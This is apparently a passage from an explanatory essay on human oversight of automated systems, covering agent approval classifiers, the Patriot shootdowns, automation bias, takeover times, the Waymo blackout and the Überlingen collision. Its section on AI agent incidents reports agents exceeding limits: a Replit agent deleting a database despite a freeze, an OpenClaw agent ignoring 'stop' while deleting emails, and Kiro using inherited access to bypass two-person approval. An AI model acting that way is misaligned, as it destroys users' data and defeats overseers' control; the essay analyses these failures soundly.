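Anthropic used these results to justify a change it wanted to make. In August 2026 it began replacing most approval requests with a classifier, a program that assesses each action and blocks risky ones. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. Users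 had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The classifier's advantage in catching dangerous commands is too large for these doubts to explain. But a reviewer that blocks everything would also catch every dangerous command, and the announcement doesn't include how often the classifier or the testers blocked safe commands. Without those rates, nobody can calculate *r* or compare the interruptions with the harm they prevent. Many users had already decided that the requests weren't worth the trouble, since a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them.

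### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the 2003 Iraq war, the people who accepted the Patriot system's mistakes had minutes to decide. The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at those it classifies as hostile. It has two operating modes, semi-automatic and automatic (CNAS, 2017). Patriot batteries appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to a Fox News report on a summary of an official inquiry. They also shot down a British and an American fighter, killing three people. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly aircraft at 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements, which matches these two aircraft out of eleven targets.

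The British aircraft, Tornado ZG710, was returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. Its destruction involved both a machine's error and a human decision. According to a written statement to Parliament (Hansard, 2004), the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry found that the immediate cause was that the battery, "in following its self-defence rules of engagement", misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar.

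Patriot's computer misclassified the Tornado because the descending aircraft met its criteria for an anti-radiation missile. These were based on anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Board concluded that they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. In the terms of the 2005 paper, this is an internal fault in the decision mechanism's knowledge, because the program applied bad criteria as written.

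The crew then accepted the classification and fired. This was over-reliance in that they accepted a wrong decision, but it is harder to call it their fault. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, they followed all the correct procedures, including an electronic check called Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), in which a battery sends a coded radio signal and a friendly aircraft answers automatically. ZG710 did not answer. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that its IFF equipment had probably lost power while appearing to the aircrew to work normally.

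The check added very little, because Patriot's own criteria already included the lack of an IFF answer. The missing answer first helped the computer classify the Tornado as a missile and then seemed to confirm the classification. An operator in this position has a low *s* however careful she is, because she has no information that the machine lacks.

The UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry lists the classification criteria as a contributory factor, along with the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and crew training, IFF procedures, and "autonomous Patriot battery operation". FlightGlobal links the last of these to the battery's communications equipment, so "autonomous" here seems to mean that the crew worked without their usual contact with other units, not that the machine fired by itself. The crew thus lost another source of information that might have contradicted the computer.

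The list is evidence of both an internal fault in the machine and an interaction fault between the machine and its crew. The criteria were broad, as though someone would check the matches before anyone acted on them, but the rules allowed the crew to fire on whatever matched. Tighter criteria would have fixed the internal fault, but another wrong classification could still have reached the crew, who had no independent way to question it.

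The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, investigated Patriot's performance and put more weight on the division of labour. According to SpaceNews, it found that the system had too much autonomy and that troops should have played a greater role in choosing targets. Under the break-even condition, a greater role helps only if the operators can tell friend from enemy better than the computer can. SpaceNews also reports that identification systems performed poorly and that nobody could combine the Patriot radar's data with those of other sensors. According to an Army briefing cited in *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003), control officers had trained for 12 years mainly on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft "have atrophied".

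There is less published evidence on the American aircraft. The Defense Science Board's summary lists it as another misidentification, but the full report is classified, so it is difficult to separate the computer's part from the crew's. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter. The fighter's crew also acted on a machine's warning about a threat that was really on its own side, and bombed the radar.

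### Explanations, confidence displays and delay

The most popular remedy for over-reliance has been to show people the machine's reasons so that they can spot bad ones. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations. In their 2026 update, they report that experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone, but they call this analysis exploratory, and those experiments may have differed in other ways. A larger gain could also come entirely from a higher *r*, with people accepting more of the machine's advice, whether right or wrong.

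In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without help or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a bare diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the bare diagnosis. The paper concludes that explanations help physicians catch errors.

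The figures only partly support that conclusion. GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, in 80 per cent of cases against 75. The advantage of the reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but it was not significant in cases where all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong. When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed 30.4 per cent of the reasoned answers, 30.6 per cent of the bare ones and 80 per cent of the top answers in lists of possible diagnoses. In this experiment, the list made wrong advice more persuasive, even though it showed radiologists alternatives.

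Visual explanations have not worked much better. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased AI advice reduced clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-rays saw the AI's decision with a heatmap of the areas that influenced it. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students).

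Citations can do harm in the same way. In the dermatology study, physicians who had the right answer kept it against the AI's wrong advice in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of its sources supported the advice, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so a physician who already found the advice convincing may have been more inclined to think the sources supported it. Still, it is easy to see how citations could mislead, because an explanation of a wrong answer usually gives reasons for that answer and none for the right one.

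Confidence displays also made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a newer trial, is more encouraging. In it, 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, with deliberate errors in three. A randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light and a score for each piece of advice. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

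The traffic light's colour came from three language models of different families, so besides showing confidence, it gave the physicians a second opinion, which the Patriot crew didn't have. The second opinion may be why the light worked, but the trial can't confirm this because the same physicians also received the accuracy figure.

Forced delay is based on the idea that people accept bad advice because they answer too quickly. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this idea in an online experiment on choosing healthier ingredients for meals (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021). Some participants had to wait for the AI's suggestion, some had to give their own answer first, and others had to ask for the suggestion. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations but did not eliminate it, and participants liked them less.

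Later evidence that slowing people down helps is weak. The dermatologists and the pathologists both answered before they saw any advice, and both groups still gave up correct answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the pathologists did so at a rate of about 7 per cent with or without time pressure, although their estimates were further from the truth when they had to hurry. A delay gives people time to use what they know, so it helps little if they know nothing that would expose the error. The Patriot crew couldn't have waited long in any case, because the Tornado was destroyed three minutes after it was misclassified, according to The Cove.

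### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will soon require some attention to automation bias. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, including many used in recruitment, credit and medicine. Providers must supply these systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also enable overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output.

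These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not cover a Patriot battery.

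Making overseers aware of over-reliance is not always enough to prevent it. The physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about the limits of language models, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. Article 14 also omits under-reliance, although an overseer who disregards the output may well be rejecting good advice. It does not require anyone to measure how often overseers reject good advice or catch real mistakes.

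Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces from a street camera to a watch list. With some exceptions for police, border and asylum work, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This should help when one of them is tired or careless, but they may well agree on the wrong person if both are looking at the same blurred photograph.

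## Handing control between machine and human

A person who rejects a machine's decision still has to replace it, either by doing the job herself or by getting the machine to do something else. In a handover, control or a single decision passes between machine and human. A handover can fail even if each could have done the job alone, because the job briefly depends on both.

### Three forms of handover

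In a takeover request, the machine asks a person to take control. For example, the hypothetical Mars rover finds no route through a boulder field and asks the operator to drive. In a decision request, the machine keeps control but needs one answer, as when the rover sends a photograph and asks whether a dark patch is a shadow or a trench. In an intervention, the person acts first, as when the operator sees the rover heading for a ledge and sends "stop".

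Each form can break at every step (the breaks are in italics):

| Step | Takeover request | Decision request | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine detects a situation it can't handle. *It may miss it.* | The machine meets a question it can't settle. *It may ask the wrong question.* | The person sees the machine doing something wrong. *She may not be watching.* |
| 2 | It alerts the person. *She may not notice.* | It sends the question and waits. *Nobody may be free to answer.* | She sends a command. *She may have no choice except "carry on" and "off".* |
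| 3 | She works out what is happening. *She may need too long.* | A person judges the situation from what the machine sent. *The picture may be poor or out of date.* | The command reaches the part of the machine that is acting. *It may wait behind other work.* |
| 4 | She takes the controls and the machine lets go. *Both may steer, or neither.* | The machine acts on the answer. *The answer may be wrong, or the situation may have changed.* | The machine stops. *The harm may already be done.* |

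Some of these breaks are internal faults, such as the rover driving into the boulder field without detecting it. If the rover instead sounds an alert at a pitch that the operator's headset can't reproduce, the fault is in the interaction between rover and operator. When a coding agent asks a person to approve each command, that is also a decision request. So was the Waymo car's question about the school bus, which got a quick but wrong answer.

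### The time a hazard leaves

A takeover works only if the person finishes before it is too late:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act ≤ time the hazard leaves

The right-hand side is the time from the alert to the last moment when she can still prevent the harm. For a rover on Mars, the left-hand side also includes the radio delay. If a signal takes ten minutes each way, a rover moving at ten centimetres a second will travel 120 metres before even an immediate reply arrives, so it has to stop before it sends a request.

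A car on a motorway often can't stop before handing over control, so researchers have measured how quickly drivers respond. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the interval from the alert, or from the event if there was no alert, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. Across 520 experimental conditions, average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds.

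Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour) alerts its driver to a stationary lorry 200 metres ahead. At that speed the car would reach the lorry in 6.7 seconds, but the driver has to start braking within 4.2 seconds to avoid hitting it. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 30² ÷ (2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop, which leaves 125 metres in which to respond.

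A driver who needs 2.72 seconds to take over, the overall average, stops 43 metres short of the lorry. Drivers holding a phone or other device averaged 3.61 seconds, which leaves 17 metres. A driver who needs 5 seconds, only 1.4 seconds more than the average for people holding a device, hits the lorry at about 62 kilometres an hour.

Averages are therefore a poor basis for deciding how much warning to give. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, note that individual drivers may have taken much longer than the average, and that collisions are outliers. The spread also grows with the average. In one experiment, people told to brake at a red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average (standard deviation 0.24), while in another, people who saw a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds (standard deviation 9.3).

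The countdown experiment also suggests that takeover time isn't a fixed human limit, since people with a minute to spare have little reason to hurry. Across the pooled experiments, takeover time averaged 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations and 3.95 in the least urgent. Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation. Because drivers use some of any extra time, a longer warning helps less than its length suggests. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review that found average takeover times of 1.14 seconds with a 3-second warning and 3.04 seconds with a 7-second one. The four extra seconds of warning therefore increased the spare time by only about two seconds, from 1.86 to 3.96.

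Drivers may use those extra seconds to look around before they act. Takeover time ends at the driver's first movement, which may be the wrong one, and Martens and Zhang note that the meta-analysis did not cover takeover quality. A driver who brakes when she hears the alert and only then checks her mirror has a short takeover time, even though she acted before she understood the situation. Earlier reviewers, who also considered quality, judged that less than 7 seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver and that 10 seconds was adequate.

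In a handful of direct comparisons, drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual alert. A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 42 metres in that time. Almost all of these results come from driving simulators, where nobody can get hurt, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

### A supervisor out of practice

Drivers in the same experiments took over about one second faster on their second takeover than on their first. Owners of reliable cars may not see the same improvement, because they may go months without a takeover, while an experiment can include two in an afternoon.

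*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they think people do it badly, and then expect a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. A more reliable machine gives that person less practice, so their skill fades, and the situations in which they have to use it are unusual ones.

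Someone who drives 400 hours a year in a car that needs her help once every 10 hours gets to practise taking over 40 times a year. If the car needs help only once every 1,000 hours, she takes over once every two and a half years.

The more reliable car can still be safer, even though its driver gets less practice at taking over. If she botches 1 takeover in 100 when practised and 1 in 10 when unpractised, then over 1,000 hours she can expect one botched takeover in the unreliable car, which needs 100 takeovers, and 0.1 in the reliable car, which needs one. But a designer who measured her error rate while she was in practice and assumed it would stay the same would have predicted 0.01 for the reliable car, a tenth of the actual figure.

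Attention can fade as well as skill. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months and posted videos praising it. On his last trip, the system was on for 37 of 41 minutes, but his hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. The car then drove under a lorry crossing the road. Wang and colleagues treat his inattention as a habit built up over months of uneventful driving. That is plausible, though a single case can't show that he would have paid more attention to a worse system.

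Simulator practice can restore some of the skill, and airlines rely on it. But Bainbridge pointed out that a simulator cannot reproduce a fault nobody has thought of.

### The transition demand in UK law

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the timing condition a legal requirement. It calls the person who may have to take over a self-driving car the "user-in-charge" and the car's takeover request a "transition demand". The demand starts a transition period. Until that period ends, the car must keep driving safely and legally, and the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for how it drives. The immunity then ends, whether or not she has taken control.

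To have such a car authorised, its developer must satisfy the government that the period is long enough for the user to prepare and take control. The car must also be able to deal safely with a user who never responds, for instance by stopping.

These rules determine who is responsible for the driving at each moment, but that person may not be steering. A user who sleeps through the demand to take over loses her immunity while the car is still stopping itself. The government also has to decide how slow a user the period should allow for, and it can't work that out from an average takeover time.

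### The San Francisco power cut

A driverless taxi has no user-in-charge, so it sends its requests to a remote worker who serves many cars. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo taxis stopped at intersections with their hazard lights flashing and blocked traffic.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes asks remote assistance to confirm that it may go. On one Saturday, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, Waymo reported days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The company said that a "concentrated spike" in requests had created a backlog, and that the resulting delays had added to congestion in some cases.

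Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. Some lights had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and sent cars to park or return to their depots. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help, and more than 96 per cent of those ended with the car driving on by itself.

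Delayed confirmation played some part in the congestion, since Waymo says so and had little reason to invent it, but how large a part is unknown. The 1,593 stops include cars stuck in ordinary traffic or behind other vehicles, and Waymo did not say how many were waiting for confirmation at an unlit traffic light. It also said that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car had needed help.

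Delayed confirmation can't explain everything that happened. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the first fire crew reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests, and found a Waymo car blocking traffic. Firefighters had to move the car before other units could get in.

Another possible cause is a loss of mobile coverage. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that the cars lost contact with the company when 5G coverage failed. Waymo's filing doesn't mention this. Bystanders can't tell whether a car is unable to send its question or is waiting in a queue for an answer, but extra staff would help only in the second case.

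The stopped cars also delayed other people. A passenger in a car waiting at a dark traffic light is fairly safe, so there is plenty of time to respond if only the passenger is at risk. There is much less time if an ambulance is behind the car. SFMTA reports that a disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m., which arrived 40 minutes late. Another car delayed a city transit vehicle by 41 minutes.

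City staff who tried to intervene also had to wait. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on hold for most of a 53-minute call. The blackout wasn't the only cause of such delays, because in June 2025 dispatchers had called five times over one afternoon without getting an effective response until the mayor texted Waymo.

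SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six the previous Saturday. The agency cautions that staff were too busy to record everything, and that it can't cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

The backlog fits the definition of an interaction fault well. The cars requested confirmation and waited, as Waymo had designed them to, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the remote workers answered more slowly than they could have, yet together the cars and staff blocked streets. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The arrangement suited a small fleet, and the fault stayed dormant until a major power cut occurred after the fleet had grown.

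### Why requests that arrive together overwhelm the staff

Waymo told the city that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help its cars worldwide, according to CBS News. Suppose each of them can answer one request a minute, so that together they can answer 70, and suppose the fleet normally sends 50. (Only the 70 workers come from the hearing. The other numbers in this example are invented.)

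If the requests are independent, 70 workers are plenty. The number arriving in a minute averages 50, with a standard deviation of about √50, or 7, so it will exceed 70 in fewer than one minute in 200. A manager looking at months of ordinary data would conclude that the service had a comfortable margin.

In a power cut, the requests are no longer independent because they have the same cause. Suppose dark traffic lights add 60 requests a minute for ten minutes. Now 110 arrive each minute and the staff answer 70, so the backlog grows by 40 a minute and reaches 400. A car that asks then waits 400 ÷ 70 = 5.7 minutes. When the extra requests stop, arrivals fall to 50 a minute and the backlog shrinks by only 20 a minute. Clearing it takes another 20 minutes, so the ten-minute surge causes delays for half an hour.

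The staff received 3,600 requests over the hour, an average of 60 a minute. They can handle 70 a minute, so the problem doesn't show up in the average.

Preventing requests is more effective than it might seem:

| Change | Backlog after ten minutes | Time to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 20 minutes |
| 10 more workers | 300 | 10 minutes |
| Half as many extra requests | 100 | 5 minutes |

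Halving the extra requests cuts the backlog by three quarters, because only the requests above the staff's capacity pile up. To cut the backlog as much by hiring, Waymo would need 30 more workers, who would have little to do on most days.

Waymo's repairs are of this type. It can now mark a region as having a power outage, which gives the cars more context and reduces how often they request confirmation. It has also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can react sooner. However, if the confirmations ever prevented a car from pulling out at the wrong moment, reducing requests also removes some of that protection. Waymo has not published how often remote workers told a car to wait.

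The simple queue does not account for where the cars are. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observes that some of the stranded taxis were blocking others. Answering a blocked car does not help while the car in front is still waiting, so staff may have to free the blocking cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as an independent case.

Power cuts and holiday crowds affect many robotaxis at once. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). SFMTA asked the state for emergency plans that grow with the size of a company's fleet. In July 2026, after gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July, San Francisco's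 mayor called for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026).

### Incidents with AI agents

Handovers also fail between software agents and their users. Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University collected 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures and classified what went wrong between the agent and the people using or encountering it. Their definition of "agent" includes chatbots and voice assistants.

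They coded an incident as low autonomy if a person took part in each step the agent made, and as high autonomy if the agent led the work while the person only delegated, approved or observed. On this basis, 453 incidents were low and 242 were high. The researchers developed 12 failure modes from the incidents themselves, and one incident can count under several:

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low | High |
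|---|---|---|---|
| **During interaction** | | | |
| Unclear agent role | People don't know that it is an AI, or in what role it acts | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance | They can't tell where information came from | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | They can't see what the agent is doing or will do | 19 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | They can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 | 36 |
| Boundary violation | It does more than the user delegated | 170 | 91 |
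| **When wrong** | | | |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it has effects | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | People see the failure too late to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop it or hand over to a person fails | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | People can't undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 |
| **Over time** | | | |
| Behavioural drift | It moves away from its role or the user's wishes | 43 | 13 |
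| Overextended authority | Permission for one purpose spreads to others | 16 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency | People come to rely on it too much | 49 | 5 |

To develop the modes, two of the researchers described 200 randomly chosen incidents in their own words, grouped the descriptions and revised the groups over more than 16 rounds. They then coded 139 incidents independently. Cohen's kappa was between 0.74 and 0.93 for the modes and 0.95 for the level of autonomy, so other trained readers could probably apply the scheme. To check what their search had missed, they screened 280 of the 2,775 database records it had not selected. They found 23 relevant incidents, which suggests that the search missed about 230 in total. The existing modes covered all 23.

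Wang and colleagues warn that the counts don't show how common each failure is in use. The databases depend on press reports, which favour severe outcomes, consumer products and stories in English, and companies seldom announce failures they catch internally. The counts of 453 and 242 therefore don't show that agents with less autonomy fail more often, since nobody knows how many people were using each kind without trouble.

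All 12 modes occurred at both levels of autonomy, so the researchers conclude that greater autonomy changes the form of a failure more than its type. They acknowledge that this result partly reflects their method, because they derived the modes from a collection of mostly low-autonomy incidents. The incidents also span 2016 to 2026, with most of the high-autonomy ones towards the end, so comparing the two levels partly means comparing old products with new ones.

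The sharpest contrast in the table is in "no timely intervention", where 54 of 60 incidents were at high autonomy. This contrast follows from the timing condition, so it is unlikely to be only an effect of reporting. An agent that acts between a user's visits leaves her little or no time to intervene. In one case, a coding agent built on the programming tool Cursor deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, along with its backups, in roughly nine seconds. A driver who hears an alarm can brake in that time, but a user who has left an agent to do a routine job may not be looking at the screen.

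In other cases people had time to intervene, but their attempts to stop the system failed. A director of alignment at Meta, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, watched an agent built on OpenClaw begin to delete her Gmail inbox. She repeatedly told it to stop, but couldn't stop it from her phone. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. At an Australian telecommunications company, an incident-management program kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it. In Germany, a man away from home couldn't silence an Amazon Alexa that had started playing loud music at two in the morning. The police went in and unplugged it.

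In each of these cases, people's usual way of giving the machine instructions did not stop it. Wang and colleagues argue that users need more controls between letting an agent run and shutting it down, such as limits it can't exceed and actions it can reverse. They also say that developers can't simply add an undo button later, because reversing an action depends on what it has left intact.

### When an agent breaks an explicit instruction

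In July 2025, a company founder explicitly told the coding agent of Replit, a software platform, not to make any changes. The agent deleted his production database anyway, then reported that it had acted without permission. This looks like an internal fault. If the agent's specification requires it to obey its user's prohibitions, and it received this one, then it broke its specification, and an investigator can establish that without examining the founder.

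The agent's confession is weak evidence that it had taken the freeze into account. A language model can produce a fitting apology afterwards whether or not the instruction affected its earlier choice. A log of the model's input when it issued the command would be better evidence.

There may also be an interaction fault. The founder presumably took a freeze to mean that changes were impossible, but Wang and colleagues point out that a prohibition typed into a prompt is only a request, which the agent weighs against its other instructions. A repair on either side would remove this semantic mismatch, and could have saved the database without making the model follow instructions more reliably. The software could withdraw the agent's write access whenever a user declares a freeze, or the product could make clear that typing "freeze" locks nothing, so that users withdraw the access themselves.

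The deleted emails are harder to classify because at least two explanations fit. If the agent read "stop" and went on deleting, the fault was internal. If the software held new messages until the current task was finished, the agent didn't receive the command in time. In that case the fault was a temporal mismatch, because the user meant "stop now" and the software treated the message as the next task. The taxonomy can't be used to decide between these explanations, because Wang and colleagues coded what the source reports described and deliberately did not infer underlying causes.

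An incident at Amazon is a clearer example of an interaction fault, although nobody there had told the agent not to act. In December 2025, an engineer assigned Amazon's coding agent Kiro to fix a bug. Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the usual requirement that two people approve changes to the live system. It decided to delete and rebuild the environment, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours.

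The decision to delete a live environment may well have been an internal fault in Kiro, but the missing approval was not. The agent used access it had, and the access system accepted valid credentials. Whoever granted that access assumed an engineer would decide how to use it, and the system could not detect that the agent was now deciding instead.

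## Conflicting commands from two decision makers

Some systems leave two parties in control of the same process at once, rather than handing control from one to the other. Their commands conflict when each is reasonable given what its sender knows, but the two are unsafe together.

### Overlap, gap and contradiction

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, treats poor coordination between decision makers as one of the general causes of accidents in *Engineering a Safer World*. She points to two danger areas: the boundary between two parties' responsibilities, where each may leave a task to the other, and the area where their responsibilities overlap. Where they overlap, the commands may duplicate or oppose each other, which makes three ways to go wrong. Suppose the invented Mars rover's operator and its planner can both steer it, and the executive adds their commands together:

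- **Overlap:** The rover drifts left. Both parties command a 5-degree correction to the right, so it turns 10 degrees and hits a rock.
- **Gap:** The operator assumes the planner watches for steep slopes. The planner's designers left slopes to the operator, so nobody watches for them.
- **Contradiction:** A boulder lies straight ahead. The operator steers left around it, the planner steers right around it, and the rover drives into it.

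In the third case, either command alone would have saved the rover. A real accident had the same structure.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet flying west and a Boeing 757 cargo jet flying north collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minutes in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

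One controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft, which were at 36,000 feet. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice management tolerated, and he was working at two screens while guiding a late Airbus towards another airport. Technicians had disabled his main telephone lines and his visual conflict alert for planned work, and he did not know that the alert was off.

Both aircraft also carried TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and recalculates their paths every second. At that height, it issues a warning about 48 seconds before the closest approach and a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend, at about 35 seconds. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

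| Seconds before collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" in both cockpits. |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet. |
| 36 | His message ends and the Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down. In the same second, TCAS announces "climb, climb" in the Tupolev and "descend, descend" in the Boeing. |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS says to climb. The instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down. |
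| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction. He then reports the other aircraft on the Tupolev's right, but it is on the left. |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing's crew to descend faster, and they do. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent". The Airbus calls at the same time, and the controller does not hear them. |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb faster. They are still descending. |
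| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

Each party lacked a fact that another party had. The controller did not know what TCAS had announced, because the automatic link that could have sent its advisories to the ground was not in use. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds. Twenty seconds before the collision, it showed the Boeing only 100 feet below its assigned height, which was within tolerance. The next picture came 8 seconds before the collision.

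TCAS had no information about the controller's instruction. Its advisories relied on each crew beginning to obey within five seconds. The Boeing's captain could have heard the controller tell the Tupolev to descend, but his advisory came in the last second of that message, and the copilot had been away from his seat without a headset. The Tupolev's crew could see the Boeing's lights but could not judge its height in the dark, and nobody had told them that the Boeing was descending too.

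Controllers in Karlsruhe received a conflict alert more than two minutes before the collision and tried 11 times to telephone Zurich. They did not radio the aircraft directly because their rules required them to consult the responsible controller before acting outside their own area. The BFU considered this correct, since a warning from a third party would have added to the confusion.

### What the manuals said

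The Tupolev's crew received two opposite commands at the same moment, and their documents did not make clear which to obey. In their flight manual, the most important means of avoiding collisions were keeping a lookout and correctly carrying out air traffic control's instructions, and TCAS was an additional instrument. The manual also prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS advisory, but one of its tables listed the response to "climb, climb" under "recommendations".

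Higher-level documents were no clearer than that manual. The TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control, then said that pilots must follow its advisories. An annex published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but it consisted mainly of technical specifications. ICAO's operating procedures, which pilots were more likely to consult, allowed them to use their "best judgement". European guidance told pilots to follow TCAS when the two conflicted, but it was not legally binding on either operator.

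ICAO also told controllers not to alter an aircraft's path once its pilot had reported a TCAS manoeuvre, but this rule gives no protection until the controller receives the report. The Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after the advisory, as soon as the frequency was free, and the controller missed the report.

The Boeing's operator had a more consistent manual, and its crew had practised TCAS manoeuvres in a simulator. The Tupolev's operator had no simulator with TCAS. Its crew had passed a course that included training aboard a parked aircraft, but neither pilot at the controls had ever followed a real advisory. The copilot, who had no official role on that flight, seems to have been the only one to grasp the advisory's importance.

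### Removing either command

The controller and TCAS both chose which aircraft should descend almost arbitrarily. The controller could have moved either one. He may have chosen the Tupolev because the strip of flight data he used to track it already showed 35,000 feet for a later part of its route. TCAS sent the Boeing down because the Boeing was about 50 feet lower, and it avoids making aircraft cross each other's height. If the Tupolev had been lower, TCAS would have told its crew to descend, as the controller did.

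| | Boeing stays level | Boeing descends, as TCAS instructed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev climbs, as TCAS instructed** | They miss | They miss |
| **Tupolev descends, as the controller instructed** | They miss | They collide |

The bottom-left cell shows the outcome without TCAS. The Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet, and if the Tupolev had descended just as it did, it would have passed about 1,100 feet below. The BFU agrees that the controller's instruction would have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted.

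Without the controller's instruction, the result would be the one in the top-right cell. An aircraft climbing or descending at the standard rate of 1,500 feet a minute covers 25 feet a second. After a five-second reaction, each crew would have had 31 seconds left, enough for the aircraft to move up to 775 feet each in opposite directions, putting about 1,500 feet between them.

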